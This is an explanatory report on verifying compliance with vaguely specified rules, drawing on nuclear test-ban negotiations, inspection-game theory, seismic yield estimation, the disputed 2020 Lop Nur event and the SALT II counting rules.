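# Verification and monitoring when the property to be checked is poorly specified

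## Checking compliance with a vague rule: the basic ideas

Verification means gathering evidence about what a party does and judging from it whether the party complies with a rule. Governments verify compliance with arms treaties, labour inspectors verify that employers follow safety law, and auditors verify company accounts. Verification is easiest when the rule sets a number. A police officer with a radar gun can tell whether a driver broke the speed limit, and the driver can hardly dispute what the limit means. Many important rules, such as a ban on a weapons programme or a requirement to keep a workplace safe, are harder to verify because the people who wrote them never settled exactly what the words cover.

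Nuclear diplomacy began with a vague rule. In November 1945 Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States called for "effective enforceable safeguards" against the use of atomic energy "for destructive purposes". *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three governments made no specific proposals for checking compliance. Two months later the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", but left open how far the inspections would reach. The commission argued over where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power and the commission stopped work.

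### What inspectors see and what the rule is about

*Verification* (Krass, 1985) treats checking as a sequence of steps. The first is monitoring, which means collecting information on what a party does, continuously or at intervals. For example, a satellite photographs a missile base, or a tamper-proof camera takes pictures inside a nuclear plant. Analysts then process and study the data. In the next step, which Krass calls identification, someone decides whether the event in the data is a violation. Officials then judge how much the violation matters and choose a response, though Krass puts the response itself outside verification. He observed that people agree fairly easily on what the evidence contains but much less easily on what it means.

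Inspection, a narrower term, means a visit or examination that gives the inspector direct access to a site, object, record or system. Inspectors often work from a declaration, which is the party's own statement of what it has or does. A visit to a listed place will usually settle whether the declaration describes it correctly. Checking that the declaration is complete is a much bigger job, because it means looking in places that nobody has listed.

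The problem with a vague rule arises at identification. An inspector can have perfect photographs of a factory and still not know whether it is illegal, because the rule concerns something photographs can't show. The target property is what the rule is about, such as "no weapons programme". A proxy is an observable feature that inspectors check in its place, such as the presence of a certain type of equipment. Validity is how closely the proxy tracks the target property.

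People often confuse low validity, which means measuring the wrong thing, with poor measurement. SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, barred either side from testing a modified intercontinental missile whose throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) exceeded that of the earlier version by more than 5%. The rule was precise, but Krass thought that the techniques of the time might establish a 5% change with only about 50% confidence. Better instruments would have solved that problem, but they would not help an inspector who measured throw-weight to check compliance with a rule about hostile intentions.

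### Four ways for a rule to be vague

Sometimes a rule is vague only because it lacks a threshold. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required states to give notice of any military manoeuvre in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. If it had said "major manoeuvres" instead, one government could have considered an unannounced exercise with 20,000 troops a violation while another considered it routine training. They would still have agreed on counting troops. This is the easiest kind of vagueness to repair, since the parties can agree on a figure later, although any figure encourages states to hold exercises just below it.

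Compliance with other rules depends on purpose. The "destructive purposes" of 1945 are an example. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or go into a bomb, and an inspector can't tell from a low-enriched batch what its owner plans to do next. The evidence has to come from the context, such as quantities that exceed any civil need, documents, or unusual secrecy.

A rule can also require a state to prove an open-ended absence, such as having no hidden stockpile. Inspectors can refute the claim by finding one stockpile, but they can't confirm it by searching empty warehouses, because a stockpile could always be somewhere they haven't searched. Krass compared this to Othello's demand that Desdemona prove she had not been unfaithful. She could not, and Krass thought that a system built to prove the complete absence of violations must fail for the same reason. The task is impossible because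 the claim doesn't limit where inspectors must look. They could check a claim that there is nothing in forty specified buildings.

Finally, some rules require a judgement of quality, such as a law that a workplace must be safe. Two competent inspectors can look at the same machine guard, agree on its dimensions, and disagree on whether it is good enough. More data will not help them much, because they disagree about the standard.

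A rule can combine these kinds. A ban on secret weapons programmes, for example, depends on purpose and also requires an open-ended absence. Officials of the Reagan administration suggested seeking simpler agreements instead. Krass replied that accepting only unambiguously verifiable agreements would rule out a ban on chemical weapons and a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. He added that some ambiguity can be useful because it allows flexibility in carrying out an agreement.

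### Random checks and the limit that the proxy sets

Nobody can inspect everything, so inspectors sample. Suppose that a party has a large number of items (containers, say) and that a share p of them violates the rule. An inspector opens one at random. The chance that it complies is 1 − p. If she opens n containers, each an independent draw, the chance that every one of them complies is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. In all other cases she has found at least one violation. So:

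detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 1% and n = 300, then 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad container. The total number of containers does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well for a million containers as for ten thousand.

The chance of finding a violation depends on p, the fraction of containers that violate the rule. If p is only 0.1%, the same 300 checks find a violation only 26% of the time, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. If exactly one container among 10,000 is bad, her chance of finding it with 300 checks is 3%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread violations than a single well-hidden one. After 300 clean checks, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the containers violate the rule, but she can't say that none does.

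All of this assumes that she recognises a violation when she sees one. With a vague rule, she looks at a proxy instead. Suppose the proxy registers only 70% of the violations that matter. The consequences depend heavily on how it misses the other 30%.

If a tired inspector overlooks three bad containers in ten at random, she can make up for it by checking more containers. The share of containers she can catch falls from 1% to 0.7%, so she needs about 430 checks to restore the 95% chance of finding a violation. But a vague rule typically leads to misses that aren't random, because the proxy detects some kinds of violation and not others. If 30% of violators use a method the proxy doesn't detect, opening more of their containers won't expose them, and overall detection cannot exceed 70% however large the sample.

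| Random checks (1% of items violate) | Perfect proxy | Proxy misses 30% at random | Proxy is blind to the methods of 30% of violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 44% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 70% |

These figures are illustrative. The 70% is invented, and for most vague rules nobody knows the real number. The important pattern is in the last column, where an agency with that proxy could triple its budget after the first 300 checks and gain only three percentage points.

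Even the 70% is generous, because it assumes that violators choose their methods without considering the inspector. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection from quality control on this ground, since a factory testing light bulbs has no adversary, whereas the inspected party in a treaty may act strategically. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the mathematical theory, likewise begins with an ordinary statistical test and turns it into a game by letting the inspected party manipulate the data. If a violator knows which proxy the inspector uses and can choose freely among methods, he will choose one from the 30% that the proxy misses, and detection drops towards zero. It drops less if those methods are all slow, expensive or unreliable, so a proxy with gaps can still be useful.

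### False alarms

An inspector can also find a violation where there is none. According to Krass, every design involves a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Analysts who monitor communications can search for a short list of key words, which keeps the volume manageable but misses anything phrased differently. Or they can listen broadly and sort out the innocent messages afterwards, but the later they catch a false alarm, the more time and skill it takes.

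A loose definition pushes inspectors to monitor more broadly. If a rule bans equipment for a weapons purpose rather than a particular valve, inspectors have to consider every piece of equipment that might serve that purpose, and most of it belongs to people making paint or fertiliser. A loose definition also makes suspicions harder to resolve. An inspector can check a suspect valve by its serial number, but no single test will clear an owner suspected of a banned purpose, so the suspicion can stay on file for years.

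False alarms quickly outnumber real ones when violators are rare, as they generally are. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of deterrence by inspection, describes inspected parties as choosing legal behaviour in the vast majority of cases. If 100 of 10,000 sites violate the rule, to use invented numbers again, a proxy that flags all 100 violators and 5% of the innocent sites produces 595 alarms, of which 495 are false. Widening the definition to take in 20% of the innocent sites raises the total to 2,080 alarms, 95% of them false. At that point, a government that receives an alarm has good reason to ignore it.

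### When inspection deters

An inspector can prevent most violations without finding every one, as long as the inspected party expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s, formalize this idea.

A party chooses once between complying and violating. Complying is worth 0. If it violates and the inspector misses it, it gains g. If the inspector catches it, it loses L. Write D for the detection probability. Violating is then worth, on average:

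(1 − D) × g − D × L

Violating the rule has a negative expected payoff, so complying is the better choice, when the chance of detection, D, is greater than g/(g + L). Here g is the gain from an undetected violation and L is the loss from being caught. At exactly that value, the party is indifferent. If L is nine times g, the threshold is a 10% chance of detection. If L and g are equal, it is 50%.

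Ticket inspection is the easiest application to follow. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analysed Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer had complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A passenger who dodges the fare saves the fare if nobody checks and pays the fine if somebody does. The critical inspection rate, above which dodging no longer saves money on average, is the fare divided by the fine, and Avenhaus reports that the actual Munich figures came close to it. He suspected that the takings disappointed partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not really random. Some richer models add time, as in Dresher's game, where the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this game. Other models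 add several sites, among which the inspector must divide her effort.

False alarms make complying less attractive, so the inspector must detect cheating more often to deter it. Suppose a complying party suffers a false alarm with probability a, and each one reduces its payoff by c. Complying is then worth −a × c instead of 0, so the inspector needs D above (g + a × c)/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 4, a 10% false alarm rate and c = 2 raise the threshold from 20% to 24%.

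If the state complies, checking brings the inspector nothing except the occasional embarrassing false alarm, so she would rather not check. But if she doesn't check, the state would rather cheat. Avenhaus shows that full compliance is therefore not a stable outcome of this version of the game. He proposes that the inspector credibly announce in advance that she will always check and how readily she will raise an alarm. She sets that readiness just high enough that the state gains nothing by cheating, and in the model the state then complies. This requires her to say beforehand what will count as grounds for an alarm, which is especially hard when the rule is vague.

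A vague rule also makes the other terms in the formula harder to estimate, starting with D, the detection probability. Krass explains that for an underground nuclear explosion of a given strength, seismologists can calculate a network's detection probability from the strength of the signal, the background noise and the distance to each station. They can do this because they know what they are trying to detect. Calibrating a detector for "weapons purposes" would need a set of agreed examples, but the rule is vague because people don't agree on what counts.

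Vagueness also reduces L, the expected penalty for being caught. A party caught breaking a clear rule has few excuses, but one caught near the edge of a vague rule can argue that its conduct was permitted, and its allies can pretend to agree. As L approaches zero, the required detection probability approaches 100%. Vagueness therefore raises the detection probability an inspector needs, in addition to making violations harder to detect.

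As for g, Krass doubted that anyone could quantify the military or political advantage of a clandestine series of small nuclear tests, or the political damage from being caught. Akira Okada writes in his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book that an inspector who only wants to detect cheating quickly can plan with technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but one who wants to deter it must also consider political quantities.

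Krass called game models "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of the simplifications that make them solvable. That is a fair warning against computing D to two decimal places for a superpower. Avenhaus calls the arms control model conceptual, meant to give insight, and reserves the word "operational" for the tram model, where the fare and the fine are public. The formula is still useful for seeing what an argument is about. Krass mentions one view that adequate verification of a test ban needs a 90% chance of detection, and another that 30% would deter any likely cheat. On the simple model, this is a disagreement about the size of the penalty, since 30% is enough if the loss from being caught is at least 2.3 times the gain from success, while 90% is necessary only if the loss is a ninth of the gain.

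### How much verification is enough

In practice governments have settled the matter with verbal standards rather than formulas, and the American ones are the best known. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was "adequately" verifiable if US intelligence would detect, in time for the United States to respond, any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended SALT II by arguing that the Soviet Union would face what he called a double bind, because it could not hide cheating big enough to matter, and smaller cheating would hardly be worth the political risk.

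This standard sets a size below which the government accepts that violations may go undetected, which amounts to choosing the p in the sampling formula. An inspector who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation if 1% of the items are in violation, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are. Whether her system is adequate depends on whether a violation rate of 0.1% matters, which can't be determined statistically.

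The standard's own wording caused trouble because, as Krass points out, "significant military risk" and "strategic balance" were themselves highly controversial phrases. The test for whether a vague rule could be checked was therefore vague too. People who thought that nuclear weapons served only to deter other nuclear weapons could accept quite large shifts in the balance. People who thought that a lead in warheads could be turned into political pressure found such shifts unacceptable, so they wanted much stricter verification of the same treaty.

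Krass adopted a division of American opinion into three schools. The substantive school, like Brown, cared about violations that mattered militarily. The legalistic school considered every violation important, because small ones test the other side's resolve and show how far it can be trusted. That position is coherent, but it requires much more sensitive monitoring, which produces more false alarms. The metaphysical school wanted proof that the Soviet Union was hiding nothing, and its motto was that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. Krass replied that this is true of anything anyone has successfully hidden, so it is not evidence of anything.

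One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would react to hearing that her husband was adequately faithful. Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative. Krass thought this was about right, since the alternative to some agreed idea of adequacy was no arms control at all, and he sided with the substantive school. He admitted that its position was hard to sell. One proposal for a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, counted verification as adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. That is only 1% a year, but it came to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or a tonne of plutonium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons.

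The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted verification to detect real threats in time and limit the number of ambiguous situations. Christopher Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, gives the definition Paul Nitze used in the 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. Verification is effective if, when the other side exceeds the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States can detect this in time to respond and deny it the benefit. Krass considered the new word little more than a way to mark a break with earlier presidents, and the definition largely supports him, since the 1970s version also included military significance and timely response.

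James Baker, as secretary of state, made the more substantial change during the later talks on strategic arms reductions. He added that effective verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk to US security. This moves some way towards the legalistic school without requiring inspectors to catch every small breach, and the sampling formula shows why it is reasonable. If 0.1% of the items are in violation, a year of 300 checks has a 26% chance of finding at least one violation. If the violations continue at that rate for ten years, the chance rises to 95%. Someone must still notice that isolated findings from different years are similar, which takes good records and some agreement on what a marginal violation looks like.

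Neither standard provides certainty. Both measure significance, which depends on the circumstances, as Ford shows with the proposed ban on fissile material production. He argues that a few undetected weapons may not change much among states that already have nuclear arsenals. China had perhaps 200 to 300 weapons when he wrote, and secret material for another 30 would not have upset the military balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, uncertainty about material for even one or two matters a great deal. If every other country had disarmed, the first hidden weapon would be militarily significant. The substantive school's forgiving standard would then become the one Krass thought impossible to meet, because an inspector would have to show that nothing remained anywhere.

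## Nuclear test bans: an undefined explosion and a limited number of inspections

A nuclear explosion should be easier to find than a hidden stockpile because seismometers can detect it from thousands of kilometres away, but they also detect earthquakes. From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about how to tell explosions from earthquakes. By early 1963 it had narrowed to how many suspicious events foreign inspectors could examine on Soviet territory each year. The Soviet Union would allow two or three, and the United States wanted seven.

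### Three inspections or seven

When experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958, only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. This was the American RAINIER test, which had a yield (the energy released) of 1.7 kilotons, or 1,700 tonnes of TNT. The experts accepted only one way to identify an explosion, which was to check the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. On real recordings, background noise often hid the first movement.

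The conference recommended a network of roughly 170 stations, which its British designer expected to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. After new tests in Nevada, American officials said the network would identify 90% of events only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s it was apparent that the correct number was about zero.

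Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling, might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel thought a tenfold cut in apparent yield was more realistic.

The United States first based its demand for inspections on a rule, proposing in February 1960 to inspect about 30% of unidentified events. It expected this to mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union and thought it would deter cheating. The demand then fell to between 12 and 20, then to between 8 and 10, and by February 1963 to seven. Better data explains part of the fall, although nobody could derive the figure of seven from an earthquake count. Seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. (Magnitude measures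 the strength of a seismic signal, and each whole step means a signal ten times larger.)

On 16 January 1963, Nikolai Fedorenko asked William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, for specific values linking seismic stations, unidentified events and inspections. The American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, reports that Foster doubted an exact quantitative relationship existed and said political judgments came into play. Fedorenko replied that the old American quota could not have had any foundation if Washington had just cut it in half. The Soviet number was no better founded, since his colleague Semyen Tsarapkin simply asserted that two or three inspections were enough. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither figure came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgment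 about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

The two sides even disagreed about what the Americans had offered. Khrushchev thought the US negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four inspections. Kennedy replied, in a letter held by The American Presidency Project, that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

In February 1963 Foster told John McCone, the director of the CIA, to expect 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, perhaps half of which intelligence could explain, according to McCone's note of the meeting (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum for the File*, 1963). Suppose that 25 events remain, that one of them is a test, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that a visit always settles the question. Three inspections would then have a 12% chance of finding the test, and the extra four would raise that chance to 28%.

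A series of tests is much harder to hide than a single test. The note mentions an American fusion device that would need six or eight more tests to become even a weapon of limited effectiveness. If six of the 25 events are tests, three inspections have a 58% chance of finding at least one, and seven have a 90% chance. Foster's staff also believed that the Soviet Union could probably get away with one test or a few small ones, but that a meaningful series would risk discovery. On these figures, three inspections would have been a fair deterrent to a weapons programme but a weak deterrent to a single test.

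Each visit also worried the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies. Krass considered this fear partly justified, since the same data can be used to check a treaty or to aim missiles. In June 1963, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, proposed a way around the problem in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two or three that inspectors could use only in those areas. In the 25-event example, about seven events would occur outside these areas. If inspectors saved all three national visits for those seven, they would have a 43% chance of finding a single test among them.

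The governments instead left underground tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provided for no inspections, so each country had to watch with its own equipment. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban would have had enough support in Congress even if the two sides had settled their disagreement over three or seven inspections.

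Seismologists largely solved the identification problem soon afterwards. Seismic waves travel through the Earth's interior and along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963.

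### Dresher's game

A small quota also creates a timing problem. Foster complained that with three inspections a year, the United States would have to save one almost until the end of the year. If it used all three by June, the Soviet Union could test in July without fear of an inspection.

The RAND mathematician Dresher had just modelled this situation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), which listed seismic events under a test ban as one application. In his game, n suspicious events occur one after another and the inspector may examine m of them. The other side can make at most one of the events a real test, and it sees how many inspections are left. The inspector scores +1 if she catches a test, −1 if she misses one, and 0 if there is none. The other side gets the opposite score.

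The smallest case has two events and one inspection. If she always inspects the first event, the violator tests second, and if she always saves her inspection, he tests first, so she has to randomize. Let p be the probability that she inspects the first event. If he tests immediately, her average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If he waits, he tests only if she has already used her inspection, so her average score is −p. She does best when these two scores are equal, which gives p = 1/3 and a score of −1/3.

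For any number of events greater than the number of inspections, the inspector's value is:

value = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* reduces to this formula when the other side plans a single violation and loses as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds.

| Suspicious events (n) | Inspections (m) | Inspector's value |
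|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | −84/176 = −0.48 |
| 10 | 7 | −36/968 = −0.04 |
| 25 | 3 | −0.77 |
| 25 | 7 | −0.48 |

With ten events, a violator facing three inspections can expect almost half the value of a guaranteed success, while one facing seven can expect almost nothing. But with 25 events, seven inspections leave the inspector about as badly off as three do with ten. An argument about the number of inspections is therefore partly an argument about the number of unexplained earthquakes, which the Americans kept revising.

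The solution also shows that Foster's instinct to save inspections was right. With seven inspections for ten events, the inspector should examine the first event only 48% of the time, although she has enough inspections for 70% of the events.

The penalty matters just as much. If it is nine times what the violator would gain by succeeding, and the inspector's reward rises to match, three inspections for ten events give a value of −0.04. Seven inspections give about the same value when the penalty equals the gain.

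Among other simplifications, the model assumes that an inspection always exposes a test. The American plan called for teams to search 700 to 800 square kilometres for radioactive debris and drill if necessary, and they might have searched the wrong area. In 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton device called GNOME in New Mexico at a depth of about 350 metres. Seismologists first estimated the depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have made the explosion look like an earthquake. Their estimated location was also so inaccurate that the area open to inspection under a Soviet proposal would not have included the site.

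Dresher's inspector also knows in advance how many events will occur and finds them all equally suspicious. The game leaves out the harm of exposing secrets to inspectors, which was the main Soviet objection. It also assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss, so it can't represent a case where both would rather have a working treaty. *Recursive Inspection Games* relaxes this last assumption. In its version, if the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the other side complies as long as she has inspections left.

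### How a legal test can look illegal

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. This rule is as precise as anyone could ask for, but a distant seismometer records magnitude, so analysts had to use magnitude as a proxy for yield. The conversion depends on the local rock. Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists later established for the main American and Soviet test sites, with yield in kilotons:

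- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

A legal 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation under that formula.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. American analysts were correcting for the geology by then, but disagreed about how large the correction should be. Underestimating it by 0.1 magnitude units would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like 204 kilotons. Recording more tests would not have helped, because the same mistake shifts every estimate in the same direction.

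An explosion of known yield at the site in question does help, but the analyst usually depends on the suspected country to provide it. In March 1960 the Soviet Union fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported a signal as strong as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would give in Nevada. This strongly suggested that Soviet rock transmitted shocks better, but Latter refused to accept it because the Russians had supplied no confirming details. The dispute eased only after American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988.

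The two governments could have avoided this problem by writing the limit as a seismic magnitude. They nearly did in 1960, when the Soviet Union agreed to the American idea of banning underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or more. Both could have checked that limit directly, but it would have been much stricter for the Soviet Union. American experts thought that 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but it turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at Semipalatinsk.

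### A ban with no lower limit

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it sets no threshold and doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Weapons laboratories use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material and study how it behaves. The chain reaction dies out in a subcritical experiment but grows, however briefly, in a supercritical one. The nuclear energy released in a supercritical experiment can be tiny compared with that of the chemical explosive, and the treaty doesn't specify whether such an experiment counts as an explosion.

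The treaty is usually read as banning even the smallest nuclear explosions. This "zero-yield" reading comes from statements that governments made during the negotiations. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2019), the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network, a group of eminent persons stressed that all signatories share it. The group was responding to reports of low-yield testing, so this common understanding had evidently not reassured everyone. A government could also dispute the zero-yield standard on the grounds that it isn't in the treaty's text.

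A zero-yield limit has a big advantage over a 150-kiloton limit because any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, so nobody has to estimate the yield. But the smallest explosions make no signal that a distant station can detect. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring (1999) argued that this made the ban unverifiable. He cited a suspected Russian test of September 1999 that US intelligence could not classify, and warned that people would treat a lack of evidence of testing as evidence that no tests had taken place.

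Spring was right that explosions below some size can't be detected. But a treaty that permitted small explosions would bring back the dispute over yield, with weaker signals and more room for decoupling. His warning about false confidence applies mainly if the monitors don't disclose what they can't detect, and the CTBTO publishes its detection limit. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, puts that limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They measure vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

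The treaty also has other mechanisms for dealing with smaller explosions, but they are unavailable until it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### The event of 22 June 2020

The latest dispute concerns a tremor near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a "yield producing" test there on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He repeated an earlier US assessment that Russia had conducted supercritical tests.

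Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that date. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below its 500-tonne level, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though location estimates for such weak signals can be very inaccurate.

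Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, was much more confident. He said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, had measured an event of magnitude 2.75. According to The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, which relays a Reuters report, he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said the data did not fit mining blasts. The two small seismic events that the CTBTO described do not justify his confidence, though the additional data he mentioned might if it is good.

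Yeaw understandably did not give a yield, since any estimate would depend mostly on assumptions about a cavity that no outsider has examined. The Semipalatinsk formula converts magnitude 2.75 to about 5 tonnes, though here it is applied to a different site and to a much smaller event than it suits. If a cavity reduced the apparent yield tenfold, the real yield would be about 50 tonnes. For the real yield to reach even 200 tonnes, the reduction would have to be nearly fortyfold.

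Independent work hasn't settled the matter either. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network, one that its analysts missed, or no event at all. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence for or against the charge in satellite images of the tunnel area, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест*.

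China says that it observes its moratorium on testing. Its embassy in Washington called the accusation political manipulation and a pretext for new American tests, NDTV reports. In March, Russia's mission in Vienna dismissed the charges against both countries as conjecture (Gazeta.ru, *В постпредстве ответили на обвинения России и Китая в ядерных испытаниях*, 2026). The mission added that the network's data cannot support final conclusions until the treaty enters into force. A state could use that argument to deflect accusations whether or not it had tested, and Russia made entry into force less likely by withdrawing its ratification.

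The positions had barely changed by the autumn. On 31 August, Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported the UN disarmament chief's warning that any new test could set off an arms race. A week later, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that the treaty had 179 ratifications and that Moscow blamed Washington for its failure to enter into force.

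### What more sensors could settle

More seismometers near Lop Nur could show whether a future signal came from one event or two, locate the source more accurately, and probably distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. They would also detect more small earthquakes, roughly ten times as many for each one-unit drop in magnitude, and analysts would have to explain those too.

Seismometers can't show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical blast can produce much the same waves. The best proof is radioactive material, either gas that leaks out or debris that inspectors find by drilling. Decoupling makes this evidence more important, because a well-muffled test may look like a quarry blast. An inspection could settle which it was if the team arrived soon enough and searched the right place.

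Even inspectors would struggle to distinguish the smallest supercritical experiments, which can take place inside a sealed vessel, from permitted subcritical ones at the same site. They would probably need instruments beside the experiment. States would have to agree to this access and write down which readings count as an explosion.

Better technology has also led governments to argue about much smaller events. In 1962, American officials worried about unidentified Soviet events of magnitude 4.75 and above. The Lop Nur event was two magnitude units smaller, so its signal was a hundred times weaker. The "effective verification" standard requires a judgment about whether an explosion that small would matter militarily, which sensors cannot determine.

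## Missile treaties: counting visible features in place of hidden capabilities

In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators wanted to limit how much destruction each side's long-range missiles could cause. That depended largely on how many warheads the missiles carried, which satellites could not count through silo lids and nose cones. Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, and antennas could pick up radio signals from flight tests, so the negotiators set limits on what could be observed in these ways.

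They relied on counting rules. A counting rule is an agreed convention that assigns a number or status to an object from its visible type, whatever it really contains. (Rules that use computing power to stand in for the danger of an AI model make a similar substitution.)

### One test marks every missile of the type

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, allowed each side 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers from 1981. At most 1,200 of these could be launchers for ballistic missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also tested it with one. Similarly, once a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for these missiles, all launchers of that type counted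 towards the 1,200.

The treaty deliberately overcounted multiple-warhead launchers. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Soviet Union kept single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles in silos that the Americans could not reliably tell apart, so the treaty counted every launcher in both areas as a multiple-warhead one. It also required that any launcher built or converted later be distinguishable from the other kind by its outward appearance.

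The treaty also capped the warheads on each existing type of missile at the highest number the country had tested on it. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven but carried no more than three in service, so the cap alone would have let the United States more than double the load. The United States also promised not to test or deploy it with more than three. Another clause limited the manoeuvres a missile makes to aim and release its warheads, so a country could not rehearse ten releases while dropping only six warheads.

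Elsewhere the negotiators replaced vague words with figures. For example, they defined a "significant increase" in test launchers as 15% or more. They had less success with a "normal construction schedule", which they defined as one consistent with each side's past or present practice.

### Telling a bomber from a tanker

Aircraft were harder to count because one airframe can do several jobs. SALT II exempted an aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences", which are features visible to satellites that show whether an aircraft can perform a heavy bomber's mission. Missing bomb-bay doors would qualify, but a painted stripe would not, because it doesn't affect whether the aircraft can drop bombs. The Soviet Union promised to give the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry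 into force.

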